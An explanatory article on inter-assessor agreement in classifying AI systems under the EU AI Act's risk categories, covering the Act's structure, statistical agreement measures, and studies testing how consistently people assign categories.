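# How consistently different assessors give the same AI system the same risk category

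## What is an AI risk category, and who assigns it?

An AI risk category is one of a small set of levels, such as "prohibited", "high-risk" or "minimal", that someone assigns to an AI system by judgement. Laws and company policies use the level to decide which duties and safeguards apply. The best-known legal example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. EU legislators amended it in July 2026.

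Some recruitment tools rank job applicants by comparing their CVs with the job description, then give the recruiter a score for each candidate or a top five. Such a tool is high-risk under the Act even though the recruiter can overrule it. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, this is because recruiters use the scores as a primary input to their decision, and a skewed ranking could shut out candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities.

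*High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the duties that the high-risk label places on a tool's maker. The maker must manage risks for as long as the tool is in use, train and test it on data that meets set quality criteria, and write technical documentation before selling it. The tool must log events automatically, come with instructions for interpreting its output, allow human oversight, and be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Once it is on sale, the maker must keep monitoring it and report serious incidents.

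If the maker drops the ranking and sells software that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search, the Commission counts that tool as exempt. The maker writes down why it thinks the tool is not high-risk, registers it in an EU database, and avoids all the duties in the previous paragraph.

A third product resembles both. The recruiter enters criteria such as years of experience, and the software searches the agency's CVs and returns a shortlist. The Commission classes this product as high-risk, but it is not very different from a database that recruiters search, and one software update could turn the database into a shortlisting tool. The Commission's entry for the exempt tool is also slightly inconsistent, because it describes the work as a narrow procedural task but cites the letter of the Act that covers preparatory tasks. This doesn't affect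 the exemption, since either ground is enough.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendment, added two more, on AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the new pair as one ban, for a total of nine. Applying a ban can still require judgement. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the new rules if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards against it are not "reasonable and adequate", and people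 can disagree about both conditions.

Systems become high-risk by one of two routes, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out. The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product listed by law in Annex I, such as a toy or a medical device, or that is itself such a product, provided the product must pass a third-party safety assessment. The use route covers the purposes in Annex III, which span eight areas:

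- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The July amendment narrowed the product route. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that reduces a lift's energy use is therefore excluded unless a fault in it could hurt a passenger, and an assessor has to decide how likely such a fault must be to count. Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements, and equivalent rules are due under machinery law by August 2028.

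Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics from their data, cannot be exempted on any of these grounds. A tool that gives job applicants a risk score based on their credit records and online activity is therefore high-risk.

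Article 50's transparency duties depend on what a system does, such as conversing with people or generating synthetic images, and apply whether or not the system is high-risk. For example, a chatbot that interviews applicants and scores their answers is high-risk, and its maker must also ensure that applicants know they are talking to a machine. For all other systems, the only mandatory requirement is a mild duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI.

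This is why the usual four-level pyramid (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk), which the Commission itself uses, is a simplification. "Limited risk" is shorthand for the transparency duties, which overlap with the high-risk level. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) therefore count only three levels in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. If a consistency study makes assessors choose exactly one of the four levels for the interviewing chatbot, it forces a choice the law does not require, and some of the resulting disagreement would come from the four-level scheme itself.

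The rules apply in stages:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Two new prohibitions | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

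The Annex III rules were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them through the amendment, largely because technical standards and national authorities were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems came out only in October 2026. The delay also covers Article 6, so providers do not yet have to classify systems under it, and there are no binding classifications to study. If a ranking tool is on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

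### Who decides

The provider usually assigns the risk category. This is the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. No official approves the category beforehand. The provider also writes the statement of intended purpose, which the Bundesnetzagentur describes as a decisive factor in classification, so it classifies the system largely from its own description. The provider of a recruitment tool also checks its own compliance, because outside assessment bodies currently have a role in only one Annex III area, biometric systems.

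Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can overturn the provider's classification. Under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a provider wrongly used the Article 6(3) exemption must evaluate the system. If the authority finds the system to be high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance within a set period or face a fine. A provider that mislabelled the system to avoid the requirements also faces a fine for the mislabelling. The procedure does not require authorities to look for systems that providers have labelled high-risk unnecessarily, out of caution.

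For some systems, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, now decides whether to reclassify. The July amendment gave it sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A model developer that sells its own applicant-ranking tool would therefore answer to the AI Office, while a start-up selling a nearly identical tool on a licensed model would normally answer to a national authority, which could interpret Article 6(3) differently.

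### Two other kinds of rating

The AI Act puts a whole system in a category according to its use. Researchers and risk managers often rate only the severity or likelihood of one particular harm, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. The Act defines risk as a combination of these two quantities but gives no formula, and Gasiola and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on how many uses the assessor counts and how the ratings are combined. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of harming the user. The risk per conversation is negligible, but over ten million independent conversations a year, harm to at least one user is almost certain. An assessor who multiplies probability by severity can rate the risk of an extreme but very improbable harm as minimal. Looking at severity first, and estimating probability only for the severe cases, puts a different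 set of systems in the high-risk group.

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, also assign risk levels to their own models, based on dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with stronger safeguards at the higher threshold. These assessments rely largely on tests of what a model can do, and much less on a customer's intended use, which decides nearly everything under Annex III. A model at a high capability level could therefore run an interview scheduler that the Commission regards as exempt.

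### Agreement, self-consistency and accuracy

An assessor is whoever assigns the category or rating, whether a compliance officer, an inspector, a team of experts, or a language model prompted with the text of Article 6.

Agreement is the extent to which different assessors give the same case the same rating. If two lawyers sort ten recruitment tools into "high-risk" and "not high-risk" and give the same answer on eight, their percent agreement is 80%. (Some of those matches would happen by luck, which measures such as kappa correct for.)

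Self-consistency is how often one assessor gives the same case the same rating on two occasions. If one of the lawyers sorts the ten tools again six months later, without looking at the old answers, and puts seven of them in the same category as before, that lawyer's self-consistency is 70%.

Accuracy is how closely ratings match a reference answer. If the Commission's examples are the reference and both lawyers call the CV-filing tool high-risk, they agree with each other but are both wrong.

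Although agreement does not show that assessors are right, disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average. The lawyers disagreed on two tools, and at least one of them must be wrong about each, so at least two of their twenty answers are errors and their average accuracy cannot be above 90%. This limit is useful because it can be calculated without reference answers, which are scarce in this field. *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, records that the Commission published its draft guidelines on classification only in May 2026.

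### Why disagreement matters

Two firms that sell the same ranking tool could classify it differently. One firm's lawyer might call it high-risk, while the other's decides that it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Once the rules apply, the first firm pays for documentation, logging and monitoring, while the second writes a memo and fills in a registration form. The European Parliament and Council evidently had something like this in mind when they cited the risk of divergent interpretation and uneven application across member states as a reason to issue guidance and standards in time.

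The applicants stand to lose more than the first firm does. The second firm is not bound by the high-risk duties to examine its training data or keep logs, so if its tool marks down women, there may be no record that would show it.

Disagreement among assessors also lets providers seek the category they prefer. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for providers choosing whichever reading of risk suits them. One of their examples is a provider that collects little data on harm, then estimates the probability of harm as zero because it has observed none. Choosing among assessors would have a similar effect. Suppose 30% of competent assessors would call a borderline tool exempt. A provider that asks one assessor has a 30% chance of getting the answer it wants. If it asks three who judge independently, the chance that at least one calls the tool exempt is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.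 The provider can then file that opinion and leave out the other two. The fine for mislabelling would probably not deter it much, because an authority has to establish that the provider meant to circumvent the requirements, and a signed opinion from a competent assessor is a fairly good defence against that.

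## How is agreement between assessors measured?

There is no single accepted way to calculate agreement. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) mentions a review that compared 43 measures for unordered categories alone. Seven measures are common enough to matter here, and the same set of ratings can get a poor score on one and an excellent score on another.

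### Two assessors and 100 systems

Suppose assessors A and B each sort the same 100 AI systems into "high-risk" and "not high-risk" without conferring, with these results:

| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high-risk | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not high-risk | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of ratings that match, which here is (5 + 85) / 100, or 90%. With more than two assessors, researchers usually count matching pairs of ratings instead.

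B could have achieved this seemingly good result without reading the files. If B had written "not high-risk" for all hundred systems, the two assessors would disagree only on the ten that A calls high-risk, and percent agreement would still be 90%.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement (Po) with the agreement expected by chance (Pe), meaning the agreement two assessors would reach if each kept their own rate of high-risk answers but handed them out at random:

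kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Assessors A and B each call 10% of systems high-risk, and they agree on 90% of all systems. By chance alone, both would say "high-risk" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of systems and "not high-risk" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, because the assessors exceeded chance agreement by 8 percentage points out of a possible 18. If B had rated the systems without reading the files, kappa would be exactly 0.

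It also helps to measure agreement on the high-risk answers separately. A and B each call ten systems high-risk, but only five of these are the same. Positive agreement is twice the number of systems that both assessors call high-risk, divided by the total number of high-risk answers they gave. Here it is 10 / 20, or 50%. The equivalent for "not high-risk" is 170 / 180, or 94%.

In a different set of 100 systems, both assessors say "high-risk" for 45, both say "not high-risk" for 45, and they disagree on 10, with each assessor calling five of those 10 high-risk. Percent agreement is still 90%. But each assessor calls half the systems high-risk, so Pe is only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. Positive agreement is 90%.

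### Why rare categories lower kappa

The two tables could easily come from the same pair of assessors, so they don't show that the second pair is better. Suppose each assessor puts 95% of systems in the correct category, whether or not the system is truly high-risk, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If half of the systems are truly high-risk, the assessors will agree on about 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. If only 5% are truly high-risk, the assessors will still agree on about 90% of all systems, but kappa will be 0.45, and B will agree with only half of A's high-risk answers.

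False alarms lower the two assessors' agreement about which systems are high-risk. If 95 of every 100 systems are low-risk, an assessor with a 5% error rate wrongly labels almost five of them high-risk and correctly identifies the same number of high-risk systems. The two assessors seldom wrongly label the same system.

Most AI systems are probably low-risk, so a regulator or a company with a large inventory is likely to be in the first situation. A report of "90% agreement" alone is then not very informative. A kappa from a balanced test set is also a poor guide to practice, because the same assessors will score much lower on a realistic mix of systems. Disagreement is also more common for high-risk ratings, which are the ones that bring duties. In the first table, a provider whose system A rates "not high-risk" has a 94% chance of getting the same rating from B. A provider whose system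 A rates "high-risk" has an even chance of getting the opposite rating from B, and so has a strong incentive to seek a second assessment.

Long checklists can hide the same problem. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) illustrates this with the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Viewers may disagree about which it is, but they all agree that it shows no other animal, so adding more animals to the list raises their agreement. Much the same would happen with Annex III if a study treated its eight areas as eight boxes to tick. Two assessors who disagreed only about whether a tool counts as an employment system would match on the other seven boxes, giving 88% agreement. Menzner and Leidner don't rule out counting matching blanks. Whether they should count depends on whether the assessors actually considered each box. An aircraft engineer's inspection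 list, for example, should be mostly blank, but the engineer still has to check that each defect is absent.

### The dispute over AC1

Some statisticians regard a low kappa alongside high agreement as a defect in kappa, and call it the kappa paradox. The most popular alternative is AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two categories, with p as the average share of systems that the assessors call high-risk:

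Pe = 2p(1 − p)

In the first table, p is 0.1, so Pe is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88, twice the kappa. In the balanced table, AC1 and kappa are both 0.80. With k categories, Pe is the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by k − 1.

Gwet's formula assumes that assessors are certain about some cases and flip a fair coin for the rest, as Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. When at least one assessor flips a coin, they have a 50% chance of agreeing. Nobody can observe how many cases involve a coin flip, so Gwet estimates the share as 4p(1 − p), which is 36% in the first table, and halves it to get 0.18 for chance agreement. This estimate is the weak step because it is low whenever one category is rare, even though a sample with few high-risk systems could still be full of hard cases.

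Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue for using AC1 in all cases. They had three assessors sort 57 clinical trials in several ways, including by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. For that question they report agreement of 84%, a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. (AC1 exceeds 84% because it starts from pairs of assessors, who agreed 89% of the time.) They treat the kappa as misleading, but their own counts suggest that a value near zero fairly describes how little the assessors agreed on the rare category, "community". One assessor gave that label to four trials, another to six, and the third to none. All three agreed on 48 trials, which leaves nine that at least one assessor called "community", and only one of those nine can have received the label twice.

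Vach and Gerke's main objection is that Gwet's term for chance agreement is actually the rate at which two independent assessors would disagree. AC1 therefore rises as one category becomes rarer, while kappa falls. The table below applies both measures to 100 systems. The last row is Vach and Gerke's extreme case, in which the assessors agree as little as their category totals allow.

| Both high-risk | Both not | Split | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
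|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 each way | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 5 | 85 | 5 each way | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 0 | 90 | 10, all called high-risk by A | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 1 | 81 | 9 each way | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 | 10% |
| 0 | 80 | 10 each way | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0% |

In the fourth row, the assessors agree no more than they would by chance. In the fifth, each assessor picks ten high-risk systems and none of them overlap, yet AC1 is still 0.76. This seems a serious flaw for a task where nearly all the duties apply to systems in the rare category. AC1 should always be reported alongside positive agreement.

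Kappa also works poorly when categories are rare. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, kappa was 0.000 on some tasks because one assessor gave every item the same answer. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which assessors agreed about 13 of 14 models. It also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which they agreed about all 14. If all 14 scores were identical, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, and the 0.00 is only a placeholder.

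When nearly every case in a sample is alike, assessors have no chance to show that they can tell cases apart, so these zeros don't mean that the assessors were bad. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) cites Kraemer and colleagues (2002) for the point that high reliability is very hard to reach in a very homogeneous population. Using a more varied sample would help more than changing the formula for agreement.

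### More assessors and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa works for two assessors. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any number. The observed agreement is the share of matching pairs for each case, averaged over the cases. If two of three assessors call a system high-risk, one of the three possible pairs matches, and that system contributes 33%. For the chance term, Fleiss pools everyone's answers, finds the share p that falls in each category, and adds up the squares:

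Pe = sum of p² over all categories

For the first table this gives 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 and a kappa of 0.44, the same as Cohen's. The two differ when one assessor is stricter than the other. Suppose all ten disagreements had gone the same way, so that A called 15 systems high-risk and B only five. Fleiss's kappa would stay at 0.44, but Cohen's would rise to 0.46. Hayes and Krippendorff think this is a good reason to avoid Cohen's version, since a consistent difference in strictness is a form of disagreement and shouldn't improve the score.

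Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of ratings for every case, which is inconvenient when busy lawyers skip some. Krippendorff's alpha allows gaps. It counts disagreement where the kappas count agreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were reassigned at random. In the first table, Do is 0.10. Of the 200 ratings, 20 are "high-risk", so two ratings drawn at random differ with a probability of 0.181, which is De. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.45. With two assessors and many cases, alpha and Fleiss's kappa are nearly equal.

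The calculation of Krippendorff's alpha drops any case that only one assessor rated, because there is no other rating to compare it with. Every other case counts in proportion to how many ratings it has. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four assessors and 12 cases, in which seven of the 48 ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the five possible values are treated as unordered names, 0.815 if they are ranks, and 0.849 if they are numbers with equal gaps between them. The results differ, even though the ratings are the same, because each calculation measures the size of a disagreement differently.

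### Ordered levels and partial credit

Risk categories usually have an order, and calling a minimal-risk system "prohibited" is a worse mistake than calling it "limited-risk". Weighted kappa allows for this by giving partial credit for near misses. On a scale with k levels, two ratings that are d levels apart earn:

- linear weights: 1 − d / (k − 1)
- quadratic weights: 1 − d² / (k − 1)²

In weighted kappa, Po becomes the average credit given to the assessors' ratings and Pe the average credit expected by chance. The rest of the kappa formula stays the same. On a five-level scale, two ratings one level apart get a credit of 0.75 with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights, so quadratic weights treat a one-level disagreement as almost complete agreement.

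Suppose two assessors rate 100 systems from 1 to 5, and each puts 20 systems at every level. They agree on 52 systems and differ by one level on the other 48, 12 at each of the four boundaries between levels. Plain kappa is 0.40. Quadratic weights give a one-level disagreement 0.9375 of the credit for a match, so the average credit is 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.9375 = 0.97. The credit expected by chance is 0.75, so weighted kappa is (0.97 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.88, even though the assessors disagreed on almost half of the systems.

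Whether that is misleading depends on what the levels are for. If each step up brings slightly more paperwork, a one-level disagreement matters little and should get most of the credit for full agreement. But under the AI Act, most duties begin together, when a system becomes high-risk. The table below assumes that these duties begin at level 4. In the first column, the splits are spread evenly, as just described. In the second, the assessors disagree only about 20 of the systems near the threshold. For ten of them, A chooses level 3 and B chooses level 4, and for the other ten, the reverse.

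| | Splits at every boundary | Splits only between levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 52 | 80 |
| One level apart | 48 | 20 |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Systems whose duties depend on the assessor | 12 | 20 |
| Kappa for "duties" or "no duties" | 0.75 | 0.58 |

All three kappas on the five-level scale are higher in the second column than in the first, but agreement on the decision that determines a system's duties is lower. Even with a quadratic kappa of 0.95, the duties of one system in five can depend on which assessor rates it.

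The pattern in the second column occurs in practice. The assessors in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* disagreed most about how easy the models were to access and deploy, and always between levels 2 and 3. The quadratic kappa was 0.912, and the study treats the splits as minor differences of calibration. That is reasonable when the scores only describe models, but would be less so if level 3 triggered a legal duty. Gwet's AC2, which adds weights to AC1, was also 0.912, so it would not have revealed the problem either. *PrivDev* (2026), which maps types of data found in software to a privacy vocabulary, uses AC2 with quadratic weights as one of the figures for deciding whether ratings are reliable enough.

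The simplest remedy is to merge the levels on each side of the threshold and calculate an ordinary kappa for the resulting yes-or-no question, as in the last row of the table. This ignores disagreements within each side, so it should accompany the weighted kappa. Researchers in emergency triage also argue over weighted kappa. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* (van Veen and Moll, 2009) lists a study of 499 children in which linear weights gave 0.55 and quadratic weights gave 0.61.

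### Numerical scores

When assessors give numbers, such as a severity score from 0 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It divides the variation in ratings into parts and reports how much of it comes from the cases themselves:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between assessors + leftover variance)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.80 means that 80% of the variation in assessors' ratings reflects real differences between cases. The other 20% comes from some assessors being stricter overall and from assessors judging particular cases inconsistently.

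There are several versions, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) gives four questions for choosing between them. Did the same assessors rate every case? Do they represent a larger population of assessors, or are they the only ones of interest? Does the result apply to one assessor's rating or to the mean of several, which is normally more reliable? Is it enough that assessors rank the cases in the same order, or must their scores match?

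The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can change a great deal depending on whether it includes the variance between assessors. If assessor A scores four systems 1, 2, 3 and 4, and assessor B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the "consistency" version leaves out this variance and equals 1. The "agreement" version includes it and equals 0.77. Only the agreement version is appropriate for risk categories, because they begin at fixed scores and an assessor who is always one point stricter will put some systems in a higher category.

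Like kappa, the ICC depends on the sample. If assessor error has a variance of 1 and the cases have a variance of 4, the ICC is 0.80. If the same assessors score a more uniform set of cases, with a variance of 1, the ICC falls to 0.50. Van Veen and Moll note that under certain conditions the ICC equals the quadratic kappa, so it can hide disagreement at a threshold in the same way.

Geijer and colleagues match measures to the type of rating and the number of assessors. A slightly simplified version that includes the measures above would be:

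| Measure | Ratings | Assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories | Two, or an average over pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | Two |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered levels | Two |
| Fleiss's kappa | Unordered categories | Two or more, no missing ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Two or more, missing ratings allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories | Two or more |
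| ICC | Numbers, or levels treated as numbers | Two or more |

### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Many papers describe kappa values in words. On the usual scale, values below 0 are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch (1977) introduced this scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* to discuss one example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had read the records of each other's patients and sorted the patients into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients (a kappa of 0.21) and 48% of the New Orleans patients (a kappa of 0.30).

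Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the example in their paper. They did not base the boundaries on the consequences of disagreement. A fixed scale also cannot account for the mix of cases. Agreement between the two hypothetical assessors who are each right 95% of the time is "moderate" in a sample with few high-risk systems and "almost perfect" in a balanced one.

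The labels become even less meaningful when researchers apply them to measures other than kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) calculated both measures for pairs of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same diagnoses, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke object strongly to applying kappa's labels to AC1. Because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, the labels make agreement look better than it would under kappa. The assessors in the fourth row of the AC1 table agree no more often than chance would predict, yet their AC1 of 0.78 would count as "substantial".

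Krippendorff's standard is stricter than Landis and Koch's, and he would reject data with only "moderate" agreement on their scale. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives his 2019 advice, which is to treat data as reliable in most cases if alpha is at least 0.800, reject it below 0.667, and be stricter if the result could endanger someone's life. The first table clearly fails, with an alpha of 0.45, and the balanced one just passes at 0.801. These cut-offs are also conventions, but they depend on how the ratings will be used.

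### What a study should report

The full table of ratings is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every other figure from it. Only the counts in Zec and colleagues' paper, for example, show that their assessors almost never agreed on "community". *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) includes the distribution of scores next to alphas near or below zero, so readers can see that nearly every score was a 4 or a 5. For ordered levels, the table also shows whether disagreements cluster at the boundary where duties begin.

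Researchers should report more than one measure, and choose the main one before they see the results so that they aren't tempted to pick whichever is highest. Menzner and Leidner recommend publishing raw agreement and the frequency of each label along with the main coefficient, plus at least one alternative coefficient as a check. They also advise looking at positive and negative agreement separately. For AI risk categories, providers and regulators would probably find positive agreement on "high-risk" the easiest figure to use.

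Each measure needs a confidence interval, and the intervals can be wide. By the usual large-sample formula, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.44 in the first table runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial". It is this wide because each assessor called only ten of the hundred systems high-risk. For the balanced table, the interval is 0.68 to 0.92.

Software doesn't always get these intervals right. Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, shows that the variance formula which several packages use for Fleiss's kappa is not valid for confidence intervals. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random thousands of times and recalculates the measure for each draw. Hayes and Krippendorff did this for five assessors who had rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-level scale. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval of 0.71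 to 0.81. They could also estimate that the true value had about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 and a 95% chance of being below 0.80, which is more informative than a label. (If they had ignored the order of the levels, alpha would have been 0.48, because most of the disagreements were one level apart.)

Finally, readers need to know who the assessors were, whether they worked independently, and how the researchers chose the cases. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random sample of the cases to which the result will apply, or something close to it. When high-risk systems are rare, a random sample of a hundred might include only five. Researchers can deliberately include more, but they should say so and weight the results to match the real proportions. For the two assessors who are each right 95% of the time, skipping the weighting would raise kappa from 0.45 to 0.81 if half the sample were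 high-risk.

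## Do people put the same AI system in the same legal category?

Researchers have rarely given several people the same AI system and compared the legal categories they chose. The most direct test is probably *Tough Decisions?* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), in which 16 people, seven with a legal background and nine with a technical one, sorted short descriptions of AI systems into the usual four risk levels. Agreement was low even on the easy cases, where participants working without help reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32. Krippendorff would reject data with an alpha below 0.667.

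### Sixteen people and eight cases

Four of the eight cases were "obvious", meaning that the draft Act dealt with them: a spam filter (minimal risk), a chatbot (limited), a system that recognises patients' emotions (high) and remote biometric identification of political protesters (unacceptable). The other four came from publications that discuss them as difficult: a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push the driver to keep going, social robots for children with autism, automatic speech transcription, and software that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending.

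Each participant classified four cases unaided, then the other four with an aid that resembles a decision tree. It consists of 20 questions about the values at stake, the system's purpose, the domain and the technology. The researchers rotated the cases, so eight people rated each case unaided and the other eight rated it with the aid. These are the resulting alphas:

| Cases | Participants | Unaided | With the aid | Change |
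|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| Obvious | Technical background | 0.27 | 0.45 | +0.18 |
| Obvious | All | 0.32 | 0.44 | +0.12 |
| Non-obvious | Legal background | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Non-obvious | Technical background | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Non-obvious | All | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.14 |

On the obvious cases, the aid brought the technical group up to about the level of the legal group, probably by supplying knowledge the technical participants lacked. All seven legal participants already knew the Act, but only one of the nine technical participants did. Someone who has never read the Act can still say whether a system converses with people, and classifying a chatbot requires little else. The legal group had less to gain. Hanif and colleagues suspect that these participants classified the cases by intuition, and that working through the questions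 made their answers diverge.

The drop on the non-obvious cases is harder to explain. One likely reason is that the questions keep the Act's own legal terms, so the aid passes the difficult part back to the user. It may also multiply the chances to disagree, because users have to settle several doubtful points separately instead of forming one overall impression. If two people have an 80% chance of giving the same answer to each of three doubtful questions, they will match on all three only 51% of the time. (They might still arrive at the same category by different routes.)

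The changes that followed the aid may not need explaining, because they rest on very few answers. Accuracy on the obvious cases rose from 65.6% to 71.9%, but with 32 answers in each condition, that is a rise from 21 correct answers to 23, one more in each group. The alphas also depend on very few answers. The legal group gave only 14 answers to the obvious cases in each condition, so one dissent on an otherwise unanimous case would have lowered its alpha by about 0.18, more than twice the drop that followed the aid. In the technical group, one such dissent would have lowered alpha by about 0.14, and the whole gain was 0.18. The researchers gave no confidence intervals, but they would have been very wide.

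Everyone also used the aid second, so some of the technical group's improvement could be due to practice, and some of the decline on harder cases could be due to tiredness. The researchers acknowledge that participants learned during the session and that the order may have affected the results.

Even perfect assessors could disagree on two of the four non-obvious cases, because the researchers' own answer key lists two categories for each: high or limited risk for the social robots, and high or minimal risk for the transcription software. Both labels could apply to the robots at once, since the transparency duties can also apply to high-risk systems. The boundary between the two lowest levels causes problems elsewhere too, and *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a test set for language models, describes it as not clearly defined in the Act.

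Participants read a one-sentence description of each system and spent about a minute and a half on it. A provider classifying its own product would know far more about it and should take longer. Participants also worked from the Commission's 2021 draft, which did not yet contain the Article 6(3) exemptions or the new points of dispute they created.

The most dependable result is probably that alpha was lower for the non-obvious cases in both groups, with and without the aid. Even the legal group got four of its 14 unaided answers wrong on cases that the draft covered. Studies such as *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) have explored whether a better aid would help, giving practitioners a web-based classification tool.

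### A hiring tool and a medical image tool

More recently, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested software that reads a system's documentation, proposes a risk level and lists the requirements that apply. In November 2026, five AI ethics experts from universities in Brazil and Finland checked its output for two open-source systems and judged each system's risk level themselves.

The first system ranks CVs for recruiters, and all five experts called it high-risk. Their agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, because the system is nearly the same as the Commission's own example. The second outlines structures in medical images and predicts body statistics from scans. The software had classified it as high-risk because it counted this as biometric categorisation, and the researchers chose the system because that point was contestable. Three experts said high-risk, one said prohibited,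 and one could not tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts gave the same answer.

Even the three who agreed may have had different reasons. One of them said that the documentation alone did not support applying the rule on biometric categorisation. An assessor could also classify the system as high-risk through the product route if the software counts as a medical device, which would give the provider a later deadline.

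The experts had seen the software's answer before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to answer "high-risk". None of them is a lawyer. The study covered only two systems, so it can't provide a rate of agreement, but it suggests that experts agree easily when the law names the use and much less when the category depends on one disputed fact.

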